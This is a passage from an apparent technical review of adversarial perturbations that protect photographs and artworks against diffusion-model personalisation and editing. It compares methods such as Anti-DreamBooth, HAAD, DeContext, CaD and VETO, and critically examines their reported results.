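They measured an identity score, which is the ArcFace similarity between the generated faces and the real person, and the share of generated pictures in which a detector found no face. On the VGGFace2 photographs, ASPL cut the identity score from 0.63 to 0.33 and raised the no-face share from 7% to 63%. With the frozen surrogate, the figures were 0.33 and 56%. On CelebA-HQ, another set of faces, the frozen surrogate cut the identity score from 0.68 to 0.48, slightly more than ASPL, which cut it to 0.50. The paper presents ASPL as the best method, but these results give mixed support for training a surrogate alongside the perturbation.

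Le and colleagues also tried versions with a reference, which pull the model's output towards one chosen target image. These barely worked, with identity scores on VGGFace2 of 0.57 or 0.58, compared with 0.63 without protection.

The protection also depends on how many protected pictures the imitator uses and how they are processed before training. The identity score rose to 0.53 when two of the four training photographs were clean, and to 0.61 when three were. JPEG compression at quality 50 raised it from 0.33 back to 0.56, and at quality 30 to 0.59. Le and colleagues say that blur and compression only slightly weaken the protection, because a general measure of image quality stayed poor. Judging by the identity scores, though, compression removed most of the protection against recognisable fakes.

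### What Kwon and colleagues found in h-space

AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth use only the U-Net's final error and treat its layers alike. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) found that they could edit a picture by changing only the features of the U-Net's middle block, which gave researchers a reason to look at that block.

Their method first runs the denoising process backwards, to find the noise from which the model would regenerate a given photograph. It then generates the picture again with a change added to the middle-block features. A deterministic denoising step has two terms:

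$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\; P_t + D_t, \qquad P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; n_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\; n_\theta$$

$P_t$ is the model's current estimate of the finished image, and $D_t$ adds back the noise needed for the next step. Kwon and colleagues use the changed features for $P_t$ and the original ones for $D_t$, so they call the process asymmetric.

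The formulas show why this matters. Suppose the edit changes the predicted noise by $\Delta n$. If both terms use the new prediction, then $x_{t-1}$ changes by

$$\left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} - \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}(1-\bar\alpha_t)}{\bar\alpha_t}}\right)\Delta n$$

Neighbouring steps have nearly the same $\bar\alpha$, so the two parts almost cancel. With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.50$ and $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.52$, the factor is 0.693 − 0.721 = −0.028. Changing $P_t$ alone gives a factor of −0.721, about 25 times as large in magnitude.

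The edit applies only during the early, noisy part of generation because, according to *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), this is when a diffusion model determines high-level content. The process then continues normally and adds fresh random noise in its last interval (*GeoNaviDiff*, 2026).

Xu and colleagues say h-space attracted them because it is homogeneous, linear, robust and consistent across denoising steps. Homogeneity means roughly that the same change to the features has a similar effect on different pictures, and linearity means that doubling the change about doubles the effect. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), for example, adding a difference vector to the features makes a face smile. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) finds that works by different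 artists form separate clusters in the h-space of a latent diffusion model at steps 0, 10, 25 and 50. Those steps cover a wide range if the schedule has 50 steps, but a narrow one if it has 1,000.

If these features encode the person's identity or the painter's style, an attack that scrambles them might do more damage for the same amount of pixel change than one that raises the loss in general. But h-space doesn't fully determine the picture, according to the paper with the smile example. A U-Net also has skip connections, which carry features around the middle block.

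### The HAAD algorithm

HAAD begins with the picture to protect and the original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Everything outside the middle block stays frozen. Each of its 250 updates works as follows:

1. Add noise to the latent of the perturbed picture and compute the ordinary denoising loss, with a prompt such as "photo of a sks person".
2. Compute the gradient of that loss for the middle-block weights and for the pixels.
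3. Change the middle-block weights a little so that the loss falls.
4. Change every pixel value by a fixed step so that the loss rises.
5. Clip the total perturbation to the budget.

With $W_h$ for the middle-block weights and $l$ for the learning rate, the two updates are

$$W_h \leftarrow W_h - l\,\nabla_{W_h} L(W_h, x+\delta), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(W_h, x+\delta))\big)$$

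The weights adapt to the perturbed picture, as they would in an imitator's training run, and the pixels keep moving to defeat the adapted weights. This is close to Anti-DreamBooth's alternation, squeezed into a single loop and with far fewer trainable weights. (The supplement to the paper gives the weight update a plus sign, which would train the middle block to denoise badly. The minus sign in the main algorithm fits the surrounding description better.)

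HAAD-KV narrows the training further, to the two matrices that produce the keys and values in the middle block's cross-attention. Xu and colleagues argue that personalisation changes these matrices a lot because they connect a token such as "sks" to what the model draws.

*Perturbing Attention Gives You More Bang for the Buck* (2024) introduced CAAT, an earlier attack that focuses on cross-attention on the grounds that these layers are especially sensitive to gradient changes. CAAT trains cross-attention weights throughout the U-Net while building the perturbation. The paper reports that it is twice as fast as Anti-DreamBooth and Mist.

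The parameter counts listed by Xu and colleagues suggest that their description of how CAAT and HAAD-KV differ is slightly inaccurate. They say CAAT treats the attention layers as one block without separating keys and values from the rest, but the 19.17 million trained weights they list for it match the key and value matrices of all the cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For HAAD-KV they list 5.24 million, which matches the middle block's whole cross-attention layer, including its query and output matrices. The key and value matrices there should contain only about 1.97 million weights (2 × 768 × 1,280), because a prompt vector has 768 entries and the middle block has 1,280 channels. The code may therefore train more than the text describes.

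### Weights are not activations

The paper defines $W_h$ as the "features (weights)" of h-space, which conflates two things. Features, or activations, are the numbers the middle block produces for a particular picture at one step, and weights are the fixed numbers it uses to compute them. HAAD trains weights, whereas Kwon and colleagues' findings concern activations.

HAAD computes its loss at the end of the U-Net, and the gradient for the pixels passes through all of the layers, including the frozen ones. The restriction to the middle block affects only how the surrogate adapts between pixel updates. HAAD does not measure how far the middle block's output moves from its clean value, as EditShield does for the latent. Its objective is therefore closer to those of AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth, which also use no reference representation.

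To examine activations after the attack, Xu and colleagues computed the main directions of variation in h-space for clean and protected pictures and compared them by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. For the top five directions, the similarity was 0.30 at a budget of 4/255 and 0.14 at 16/255, which they take as evidence that HAAD-KV changes the semantic structure. This evidence would be more convincing with a baseline, such as random noise of the same size or two different sets of clean pictures. For the top 50 directions, the similarity is already 0.02 at the smallest budget, but minor directions of variation can easily differ between two samples of ordinary pictures.

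Other attacks define their objective on internal states. *Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (2025) targets the features of a U-Net, and *Distraction Is All You Need* (2024) targets the attention on chosen prompt words. In *Step Vulnerability Guided Mean Fluctuation Adversarial Attack against Conditional Diffusion Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) classify *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) as an attack on the internal structure of the U-Net. DeContext, VETO and the copying attack of Abdel Magid and colleagues target attention in diffusion transformers.

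Yu and colleagues compared an attack of this general kind, which pushes an embedding away from its clean value, with AdvDM on inpainting. They measured the damage with FID, a statistical distance between sets of pictures that grows as the results get worse. With large masks, AdvDM did more damage, scoring 18.4 against 17.1 for the embedding attack and 10.6 for unprotected pictures. With thin masks, the embedding attack did more, scoring 19.0 against 15.6, so neither kind of objective was clearly better.

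### Which denoising step to attack

Any attack on the denoising loss must choose a step for each update, and AdvDM picks one at random. Yu and colleagues argue that this wastes effort, because attacking at some steps does much more damage than attacking at others. They give three reasons, which partly work against each other.

The first concerns how errors grow. If an attack shifts the noisy latent at step $n$ by $\xi$, solving the noise-mixing formula for the clean latent shows that the estimate of it shifts by

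$$\Delta z_0 = \frac{\xi}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}}$$

This is largest at the noisiest steps, where $\bar\alpha_n$ is close to zero. But the denoiser is harder to disturb at those steps, because its input is almost pure noise and the noise is easy to predict. The shift that an attack achieved fell roughly linearly with the step number, to about a fifth of its starting value at the last step, $T$. A perturbation computed at one step also affects the other steps, but more distant ones less, so the extreme steps are poor choices.

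Yu and colleagues fitted curves to these effects and combined them into a score for each step. The score peaks near $0.8T$, a noisy step early in generation. They then attacked individual steps of three models, two with 1,000 steps and one with 2,000, using 1,000 images for each. The damage peaked at about $0.8T$ in all three. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that edits to h-space work in the noisy part of the process, although neither group tested the connection.

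Yu and colleagues made AdvDM stronger by fixing its step at the highest-scoring one. Its FID on inpainting rose from 18.4 to 22.9 with large masks and from 15.6 to 19.8 with thin ones. Their own attack, which raises the mean of the predicted noise instead of the loss, improved more, and its FID rose from 33.4 to 52.5 with large masks. With 1,000 updates instead of 70, sampling many steps in proportion to their scores worked slightly better than using only the highest-scoring step.

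These experiments attacked pictures fed directly into a fixed model for inpainting or upscaling. It is an open question whether $0.8T$ is also the best step when an imitator retrains the model, and the HAAD experiments do not vary the step.

### How well HAAD works

Xu and colleagues protected 200 photographs of 10 people from CelebA-HQ and 200 paintings by 10 artists from WikiArt, with a budget of 4/255. They then personalised Stable Diffusion with two methods. DreamBooth with LoRA trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, and Custom Diffusion trains only cross-attention layers. The comparison included ACE, a targeted attack that pushes the model towards a fixed pattern.

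In the table, a low identity score and a high no-face share mean strong protection. The last column gives the CLIP similarity between generated and original paintings, and a lower value also means stronger protection.

| Attack | Identity, DreamBooth | No face, DreamBooth | Identity, Custom Diffusion | No face, Custom Diffusion | Paintings, DreamBooth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.690 | 0.5% | 0.691 | 0.5% | 64.5 |
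| AdvDM | 0.763 | 0.5% | 0.672 | 1.5% | 61.1 |
| ACE | 0.608 | 1.5% | 0.607 | 5.5% | 58.7 |
| CAAT | 0.555 | 8.0% | 0.576 | 18.5% | 58.6 |
| HAAD | 0.518 | 8.5% | 0.566 | 15.0% | 58.6 |
| HAAD-KV | 0.508 | 10.0% | 0.561 | 18.5% | 58.3 |

HAAD-KV has the best or joint best result in every column, but its lead over CAAT is small in all but the first. The paper reports no margins of error for these scores, and ten people is a small sample. With a prompt that the personalised model had not seen in training, "a dslr portrait of sks person", HAAD scored 0.590, almost the same as CAAT and ACE (both 0.592), while HAAD-KV still had the best score, 0.568.

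CAAT is the most useful comparison, since it ran with the same number of updates, learning rate and pixel step as HAAD and differed mainly in which weights could adapt. AdvDM is a poor control for whether adapting the weights helps. The original method leaves the model fixed, but Xu and colleagues list 859.52 million updated parameters for it, which is the whole U-Net, and ran it with a different pixel step. A better test of the h-space idea would run the HAAD loop once with frozen weights and once with another block of similar size. Without those runs, we can't tell whether the middle block is the reason HAAD-KV works slightly better than its rivals in the table.

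The protection is also partial. A face detector still found a face in 90% of the pictures from the DreamBooth model, and the identity score fell by about a quarter. Anti-DreamBooth reported much larger effects, but with a larger budget, full DreamBooth training and different photographs. The HAAD tables do not include Anti-DreamBooth.

In return, the perturbation is hard to see. Xu and colleagues showed 26 volunteers pairs of original and protected photographs and asked which one had changed, with "both are the same" as a third option. They were right 35% of the time at 4/255 (about chance), 61% at 8/255 and 88% at 16/255.

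HAAD does little against the kind of editing that PhotoGuard was built to stop. Xu and colleagues tested HAAD on SDEdit, an older kind of editor that starts from a noised photograph. On the face photographs, HAAD-KV lowered the CLIP similarity from 79.3 to 75.6, and ACE lowered it to 75.5.

### HAAD's own purification tests

Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of owner-side protection that an owner cannot adjust a perturbation after publishing the picture. Anyone who wants to remove it can try several methods and keep the one that works.

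Xu and colleagues applied noise, blur, JPEG compression, resizing and super-resolution to the protected photographs, each in a separate test. They then trained DreamBooth with LoRA on the results and scored the generated pictures with CLIP-IQA, a quality measure reported so that higher scores mean worse pictures. HAAD-KV scored highest in nearly all of these tests. However, the treatments themselves can also lower picture quality. Heavy JPEG compression (quality 20) raised AdvDM's score from 24.0 to 32.9, although compression is very unlikely to have strengthened AdvDM's protection. The paper gives no scores for unprotected photographs after the same treatment, so readers can't easily tell how much of HAAD-KV's 39.6 in that test comes from the attack.

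The results under mild compression are clearer, and suggest that some of HAAD-KV's effect on picture quality survives. At JPEG quality 70, HAAD-KV scored 29.3, down from 31.8 before compression, while AdvDM scored 21.9, close to the 21.3 of untouched photographs. But an attack can keep some of its effect on quality while losing much of its effect on likeness. At the same setting, CAAT's quality score was 26.1, still well above that of untouched photographs, but the CLIP similarity between its generated and original faces rose from 72.2 to 80.0, compared with 83.1 without any attack.

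The supplement tests HAAD-KV against two methods for removing protective perturbations: Noisy Upscaling, which adds noise to the picture and then upscales it with a model, and IMPRESS, an earlier purification method. HAAD-KV had lowered the CLIP similarity from 83.1 to 71.9. Similarity rose to 77.6 after Noisy Upscaling and to 74.6 after IMPRESS, recovering about half and a quarter of the loss respectively. Xu and colleagues conclude that HAAD-KV withstands purification, since the personalised models still failed to reproduce the person faithfully. However, they give no identity scores for this test, and half the loss is a lot to recover with an off-the-shelf method. Independent researchers who studied removal have been more critical of this kind of protection.

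In the same table, the protected picture has a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 59.95 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of a quarter of one pixel level. An attack that takes 250 steps within a budget of four levels should change the picture far more than that, so this figure casts some doubt on the rest of the table.

### What depends on the U-Net

All the measured results for HAAD come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, which share nearly the same U-Net. Xu and colleagues show a few distorted example pictures for Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer, and call the result inconclusive. Le and colleagues measured Anti-DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1 and added examples from one commercial personalisation service. The step-vulnerability curve comes from two latent diffusion models and the upscaler SR3.

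A diffusion transformer has no reduced-size middle block, so neither h-space nor the HAAD restriction has an obvious counterpart there. The loss that all these attacks use carries over, and someone could run the HAAD loop on a transformer by training other weights, though it isn't clear from the U-Net results which weights to choose.

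## DeContext, VETO and Copying-as-Defense: three ways to attack attention in a diffusion transformer

A diffusion transformer has no middle block to disrupt, but an editor built on one still uses attention to move information from the source image into the canvas tokens. Three recent attacks perturb the source image to interfere with this transfer. DeContext (December 2025) lowers the attention from canvas tokens to the source. VETO (July 2026) raises the entropy of the attention between source and canvas in both directions. Copying-as-Defense, or CaD (October 2026), raises the attention from canvas tokens to the source until the editor reproduces the image instead of editing it.

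DeContext and CaD push the same quantity in opposite directions, yet both make edits fail. This is possible partly because an edit can fail in two ways. The output can follow the instruction but show a different person, or it can ignore the instruction.

### How the editors read a source image

*Token Pruning for In-Context Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes FLUX.1 Kontext as a 12-billion-parameter model with 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks. In a double-stream block, text and image tokens have separate weights, and the two streams interact only in the attention step, as *Overpainting* (2026) explains. In a single-stream block, all tokens share the same weights. FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit use the same layout, each with 8 double-stream blocks, followed by 48 single-stream blocks in FLUX.2 and 38 in FIBO-Edit.

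In both kinds of block, canvas tokens and source tokens can attend to each other. Only the canvas carries over from one denoising step to the next. The program feeds in the same source latent and text embedding each time, and the network recomputes their internal states alongside the updated canvas. A perturbed photograph can therefore disturb the attention at every step.

FIBO-Edit also receives some information about the photograph as text. It takes its instruction in JSON, which a separate vision-language model writes from the photograph and the user's short request. The JSON describes both the source image and the planned edit.

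Text tokens can carry information about the source image even when the prompt doesn't describe it. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) traced this in FLUX.2 in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*. In one test, they blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens in every layer and checked which properties of the source disappeared from the output. Blocking attention from the text tokens to the source destroyed its colour and style far more often than blocking attention from the canvas tokens to the source. The reverse was true for a person's identity.

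In another test, they took the text tokens' internal states from the middle of an edit and put them into a separate generation that had no source image and an empty prompt. A model judge found the source's colour in every output and its style in 92% of them, but never the person's identity. So in FLUX.2, a face seems to pass directly from the source image to the output, while colour, style and setting pass through the text tokens. An attack that cuts only the direct route should stop the editor from reproducing the face, but may let it keep the colour, style and setting. That would help someone worried about impersonation more than a painter protecting a style.

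### Setting the attention by hand

Let $a_j$ be the weight that one canvas token gives to token $j$ in one attention head, and let $m$ be the attention mass on the source, which is the sum of $a_j$ over the source tokens. Someone running the model can overwrite these weights in two simple ways that keep their total at one:

$$\text{suppress: } a'_j = \begin{cases} a_j/(1-m) & j \text{ not in source} \\ 0 & j \text{ in source} \end{cases} \qquad \text{concentrate: } a'_j = \begin{cases} 0 & j \text{ not in source} \\ a_j/m & j \text{ in source} \end{cases}$$

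In the earlier example, the attention masses were 0.2 on the text, 0.5 on the canvas and 0.3 on the source. Suppression changes them to 0.286, 0.714 and 0, and concentration changes them to 0, 0 and 1.

Shen and colleagues first deleted the attention from the canvas to the source image while FLUX.1 Kontext was generating. The resulting picture depended only on the text prompt, which convinced them that attention was the right target.

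Abdel Magid and colleagues tried both suppression and concentration on the same model, first in block 0 alone and then in more and more of the early double-stream blocks. The editor still produced plausible pictures that followed the instruction under suppression. With concentration, the output turned into a reproduction of the source photograph as they included more blocks.

They repeated this with a plain black source image. Suppression still gave a new picture that fitted the instruction, while concentration gave a black picture. The black image is a useful control because it contains nothing to edit, so the picture under suppression must have come from the text and what the model learned in training. The black output shows that concentration makes the editor follow the source.

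They also measured PickScore, which rates how well an output fits a caption of the requested edit, on 10 synthetic full-body pictures from BodyBench. The score stayed high and nearly flat under suppression, but fell under concentration as the number of blocks grew. PickScore doesn't measure whether the output shows the right person, so a flat score is compatible with Shen and colleagues' finding that suppression detaches the output from the source. The suppression was also incomplete, because all 38 single-stream blocks could still attend to the source picture.

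### DeContext: lowering the mass on the source

A photograph's owner can't overwrite attention weights on somebody else's computer. But changing the pixels changes the source tokens' keys, and with them the scores that the softmax converts into weights. DeContext looks for pixel changes that maximise

$$L_{\text{DeContext}} = 1 - \operatorname{mean}(m)$$

where the mean runs over canvas tokens, attention heads and a chosen set of blocks. The mass can approach zero but never reach it. If the perturbation lowers every source score by $s$, then the mass becomes

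$$m' = \frac{m\,e^{-s}}{m\,e^{-s} + 1 - m}$$

and lowering the scores by 2.1 takes a mass of 0.3 down to 0.05.

Shen and colleagues used two measurements to choose which blocks and denoising steps DeContext targets. Before the attack, the source's attention mass was high in the early and middle part of the network, so DeContext acts on single-stream blocks 0 to 25. The training loss was most sensitive to the source at the noisy steps, early in generation, so DeContext samples only the noisiest 2% of steps.

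The comparison they built for it, Diff-PGD, uses no attention. For an instruction $p$, the editor first makes an edit of the clean photograph, with latent $z_p^*$. The attack then changes the photograph so that the denoiser gets worse at reconstructing that edit:

$$L_{\text{Diff-PGD}} = \big\| \hat v\big(z_t, E(x+\delta), p\big) - (n - z_p^*) \big\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the clean edit's latent mixed with noise $n$, $E(x+\delta)$ is the latent of the protected photograph, and $\hat v$ is the predicted velocity. (Shen and colleagues print $z_t - z_p^*$ in place of $n - z_p^*$. That is the same direction scaled by the noise level, so at very noisy steps the two versions nearly coincide.)

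On VGGFace2 portraits of 50 people, with the instruction "a photo of this person", DeContext cut the average identity score from 0.78 to 0.16, while Diff-PGD cut it only to 0.60. On CelebA-HQ, the score fell from 0.79 to 0.12 with DeContext and to 0.68 with Diff-PGD. A face detector found a face in practically every DeContext output, as Shen and colleagues intended, since they wanted clean, realistic pictures of someone else. Halving the budget weakened the effect considerably, and the identity score on VGGFace2 fell only to 0.40.

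DeContext also worked on a second transformer editor, Step1X-Edit, where the identity score for the same instruction fell from 0.62 to 0.13. It did badly on instructions for a whole new scene. When the editor was told to turn a photograph into a mountain hiking scene with a climbing pose, a backpack and snowy peaks, it produced nearly the same picture with or without the attack. Shen and colleagues think the editor already attends little to the source image in such cases, so the attack has little to suppress.

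### Copying-as-Defense: raising it instead

CaD maximises

$$L_{\text{CaD}} = -\operatorname{mean}\big((1-m)^2\big)$$

which is highest when every canvas token puts all of its attention on the source. On FLUX.1 Kontext the mean covers double-stream blocks 0 to 9, and on FIBO-Edit blocks 0 to 3.

CaD's objective differs from DeContext's in its square as well as its sign. Suppose one canvas token has a source mass of 0.9 and another has 0.1. Their average is 0.5, the same as for two tokens at 0.5, so DeContext's objective has the same value in both cases. CaD's penalty is 0.41 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so the optimiser pushes hardest on the tokens that still attend mostly to something other than the source.

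Abdel Magid and colleagues argue that this matters for full-body photographs. In one close-up portrait, 944 of the 1,024 image tokens belonged mostly to the person. In a full-body picture, only 322 did, and 49 covered the face. An attack on the plain average could therefore score well through the background and leave the face readable. The argument makes sense, but their averages on Kontext give it little support. With DeContext protection at 12/255, 21.0% of edits succeeded on portraits, only slightly fewer than the 24.9% on full-body photographs.

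They tested the direction of the attack more directly on BodyBench with Kontext. Two runs used the same double-stream blocks, budget and number of updates, and differed only in whether they lowered or raised the source's attention mass. Without protection, 81.6% of edits succeeded. Lowering the mass reduced the rate to 80.7%, and raising it reduced the rate to 5.1%.

However, Abdel Magid and colleagues describe the copies behind the 5.1% as lossy. A faithful copy would keep the face, but the ArcFace similarity between output and original was only 0.27, compared with 0.78 for edits of unprotected photographs. On portraits it was 0.33, compared with 0.91. The perturbation changes the source tokens' values as well as their keys, so the editor may be copying damaged content. This loss probably doesn't matter to the owner, since the output shows neither the requested edit nor a recognisable face.

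The two attacks make edits fail in different ways. With DeContext on BodyBench, PickScore was 22.3, almost the same as the 22.4 without protection, while face similarity fell to 0.28. The editor still carried out the instruction, but the output showed a different person. CaD lowered PickScore to 18.7. On a measure of how well the change from original to output matches the change in caption, CaD scored 0.04, DeContext 0.27 and unprotected edits 0.35.

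### Direction and location

The 80.7% and 5.1% runs show that the outcome in Kontext's early double-stream blocks depends on whether the attack raises or lowers attention mass. Lowering it can still work in other blocks. DeContext lowers it in the single-stream blocks, and it cut edit success to 24.9% on the same photographs at the same budget.

DeContext also differs from the 80.7% run in other ways, including the instructions it uses during optimisation, so location may not explain the whole gap between 80.7% and 24.9%. Shen and colleagues tested location more cleanly by changing only which blocks they attacked. Attacking all the double-stream blocks left an identity score of 0.52, while attacking single-stream blocks 0 to 25 lowered it to 0.13 and attacking single-stream blocks 12 to 37 lowered it to 0.20. Two groups have therefore found that suppression in Kontext's double-stream blocks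 is weak.

One plausible reason is that canvas tokens prevented from attending to the source early on can still attend to it in any of the 38 blocks that follow. If they instead attend only to the source early on, they enter those blocks already full of source content, and the later blocks may be unable to start the edit over. Nobody has tested this explanation or reported what happens when the attention mass on the source is raised in the single-stream blocks.

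The result also doesn't carry over to FLUX.2. Grebe and colleagues replaced VETO's objective with mass suppression and kept the rest of the method the same, including its target, the first double-stream block. On VetoBench, at a budget of only 4/255, edit success was 8.3%, compared with 81.0% without protection, so suppression in an early block had a strong effect. Their version suppresses attention in both directions and computes the gradient by a different route. Either of these, or the editor itself, might explain the difference from Kontext.

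With DeContext's own recipe, 62.3% of the same edits still succeeded on FLUX.2 at 4/255. Both attacks suppress attention mass, so the 54-point gap must come from their other differences: the blocks, the stand-in for the canvas, the gradient route, the optimiser and the directions covered. Replacing suppression with VETO's entropy objective lowered edit success by only another 5 points.

### VETO: more entropy in both directions

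Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. VETO maximises the sum of two entropies, one for canvas tokens reading the source and one for source tokens reading the canvas:

$$L_{\text{VETO}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{canvas}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{source}} \big[\,h(A_{ij}) + h(A_{ji})\,\big], \qquad h(a) = -a\log a$$

The weights come from the full softmax over text, canvas and source, so the weights from one canvas token to the source add up to its mass $m$ and not to one. This makes the entropy depend on two things. Write $q_j = a_j/m$ for the way in which the mass is divided among the source tokens, and $H(q)$ for the entropy of that division. A single canvas token reading the source then contributes

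$$H = m\,H(q) - m\log m$$

Suppose a canvas token spreads an attention mass of 0.3 equally over four source tokens, 0.075 each. With natural logarithms, the spread contributes $0.3 \times \ln 4 = 0.416$ and the mass contributes $-0.3 \times \ln 0.3 = 0.361$, for a total of 0.777. If the whole 0.3 goes to one token, the spread contributes nothing and the total drops to 0.361. If the mass doubles to 0.6, still spread equally over the four tokens, the total rises to 1.138.

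So VETO rewards a larger mass as well as a more even spread. The derivative with respect to $m$ is $H(q) - \ln m - 1$, which is positive for every mass below one as long as $H(q)$ is at least 1. Equal attention to just three tokens puts $H(q)$ above 1, and a 512 × 512 picture has 1,024 source tokens. In practice, then, VETO usually pushes the mass up, as CaD does, while DeContext pushes it down.

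CaD's objective doesn't constrain which source tokens a canvas token attends to, so a token forming an eye can keep attending to the eye in the photograph, and the result is something like a copy. VETO's objective is best met when the canvas token attends equally to the whole photograph. The token would then receive an average of everything in the picture, which contains very little about the eye.

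Grebe and colleagues separated the two parts using a normalised entropy, which measures only the spread. Each run in the table uses VETO's recipe and changes only the objective or the direction. The figures are edit success rates in percent on all 300 VetoBench tasks, at 4/255 for FLUX.2 and 12/255 for FIBO-Edit.

| Objective | FLUX.2 | FIBO-Edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected | 81.0 | 58.0 |
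| VETO | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Spread only | 10.3 | 20.0 |
| Mass suppression | 8.3 | 29.3 |
| VETO, canvas reading source only | 9.0 | 17.3 |
| VETO, source reading canvas only | 3.7 | 27.7 |

The full objective is best on both editors, although everything in the table protects well on FLUX.2. There, mass suppression did slightly better than VETO on open-frame edits (5.3% against 6.0%) but worse on closed-frame ones (11.3% against 0.7%).

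The last two rows are more surprising. On FLUX.2, disrupting attention from source tokens to the canvas achieved nearly the whole effect by itself, and neither DeContext nor CaD targets that direction. On FIBO-Edit, disrupting that direction had much less effect than disrupting the other. The best direction to attack apparently varies even between editors with similar designs.

### Standing in for an unknown instruction and canvas

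To compute attention, the owner has to run the editor, which needs an instruction and a canvas. In the real edit, a stranger will choose the instruction, and the canvas will change from pure noise to a finished picture that depends on that instruction.

DeContext guesses the instruction using a pool of 60, which covers facial expressions, accessories, poses, changes of appearance or scene, and combinations of these. Shen and colleagues left their two main test prompts out of the pool. They also used four further instructions to test whether the protection generalises, but one of these, "Add glasses to this person.", is in the pool word for word, and two others closely resemble entries for anger and makeup. Protection was weakest for the instruction least like anything in the pool, which was about looking at a mirror. Its identity score fell from 0.72 to 0.36, while the scores for the others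 ended between 0.07 and 0.21.

DeContext uses pure noise as the canvas. This is nearly correct at the noisy steps it samples, and it removes the need for a finished edit to train on. Diff-PGD needs finished edits, so in Abdel Magid and colleagues' implementation, the editor generates one from the clean photograph for each instruction drawn from the pool and stores it for later updates.

CaD runs with an empty instruction, on the reasoning that if the canvas tokens attend only to the source, the instruction's wording cannot influence them and there is no need to guess it. On FIBO-Edit, the vision-language model writes one description per photograph from the empty instruction. CaD samples the same noisy steps as DeContext.

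CaD's loss depends only on the early blocks, so the forward pass can stop there. On Kontext, each CaD update took 0.65 seconds, compared with 1.23 for DeContext, and the full 1,000 updates took about 11 minutes. After 300 updates, which took roughly three minutes, CaD's results on BodyBench were already better than the final results of the other attacks.

VETO uses an empty instruction too, but builds its canvas from the protected photograph:

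$$c_t = (1-t)\,E(x+\delta) + t\,n$$

This resembles the canvas of a real edit that keeps much of the photograph, so the canvas and source tokens share content that attention can match. Each update averages the gradient over ten values of $t$.

In this formula, the gradient can reach the pixels through the source tokens or through the canvas, which now also depends on $\delta$. VETO uses only the canvas route, even though the protected photograph enters a real edit only as the source. On FLUX.2, the canvas route protected photographs much better: switching to the source route raised edit success from 3.3% to 22.0%. A pure-noise canvas, which also forces the gradient through the source, gave 17.3%. On FIBO-Edit, the choice of route barely affected edit success. The experiments don't show why the canvas route helps so much on one editor and not on the other.

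VETO reads a single block on FLUX.2, so it also needs relatively little time and memory. A hundred updates took 70 seconds and about 34 GB of memory on an A100 graphics card, while DeContext took nearly three minutes and 66 GB.

### VETO against DeContext

VetoBench contains 300 tasks: 100 harmless ones, 100 that would damage the depicted person's reputation and 100 that add graphic violence. Half of each group are closed-frame edits, which stay within the existing scene, and half are open-frame edits. Grebe and colleagues generated the source pictures with Gemini, so none of the people are real. Two of the researchers reviewed more than 1,000 candidates and kept only those that both accepted.

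The table gives edit success in percent, as scored by the model judge and then by human raters, along with the LPIPS of the protected photograph. Each attack runs at its own best-compromise budget, as in the same study's PhotoGuard and EditShield results. VETO's budget was 4/255 on FLUX.2 and between 8/255 and 16/255 on FIBO-Edit, while DeContext's ranged from 12/255 to 32/255.

| Editor and test | Unprotected | DeContext | LPIPS | VETO | LPIPS |
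| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.2, closed-frame | 78.7 / 89.3 | 20.7 / 38.0 | 0.23 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.06 |
| FLUX.2, open-frame | 83.3 / 88.7 | 42.0 / 50.7 | 0.21 | 6.0 / 7.3 | 0.05 |
| FLUX.2, AnyEdit | 78.7 / 67.3 | 24.3 / 36.7 | 0.30 | 2.7 / 1.7 | 0.12 |
| FLUX.2, EditBench | 70.0 / 66.0 | 25.7 / 35.0 | 0.30 | 2.3 / 1.3 | 0.11 |
| FIBO-Edit, closed-frame | 67.3 / 86.0 | 5.3 / 20.0 | 0.25 | 5.3 / 12.7 | 0.27 |
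| FIBO-Edit, open-frame | 48.7 / 58.7 | 25.3 / 34.7 | 0.23 | 14.7 / 16.7 | 0.24 |
| FIBO-Edit, AnyEdit | 57.0 / 65.0 | 9.0 / 17.3 | 0.28 | 13.3 / 22.0 | 0.24 |
| FIBO-Edit, EditBench | 70.7 / 79.7 | 18.7 / 34.3 | 0.34 | 17.7 / 19.0 | 0.42 |

VETO performs best in every comparison on FLUX.2, and its perturbations are much harder to see. DeContext's weakness on open-frame edits is consistent with the failure Shen and colleagues found with the hiking scene. Results were similar in a small test on 40 photographic examples from another benchmark, GEditBench v2, where 2.5% of edits still succeeded with VETO and 32.5% with DeContext.

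VETO and DeContext perform similarly on FIBO-Edit, although VETO is clearly better on open-frame edits. On AnyEdit, DeContext stops more edits at a somewhat higher LPIPS. On EditBench, the model judge rates the two almost equally and DeContext's perturbation is less visible, but human raters accepted far fewer of the VETO edits. DeContext has the better score on Grebe and colleagues' own compromise metric for AnyEdit and EditBench, and for closed-frame edits as well, by a small margin.

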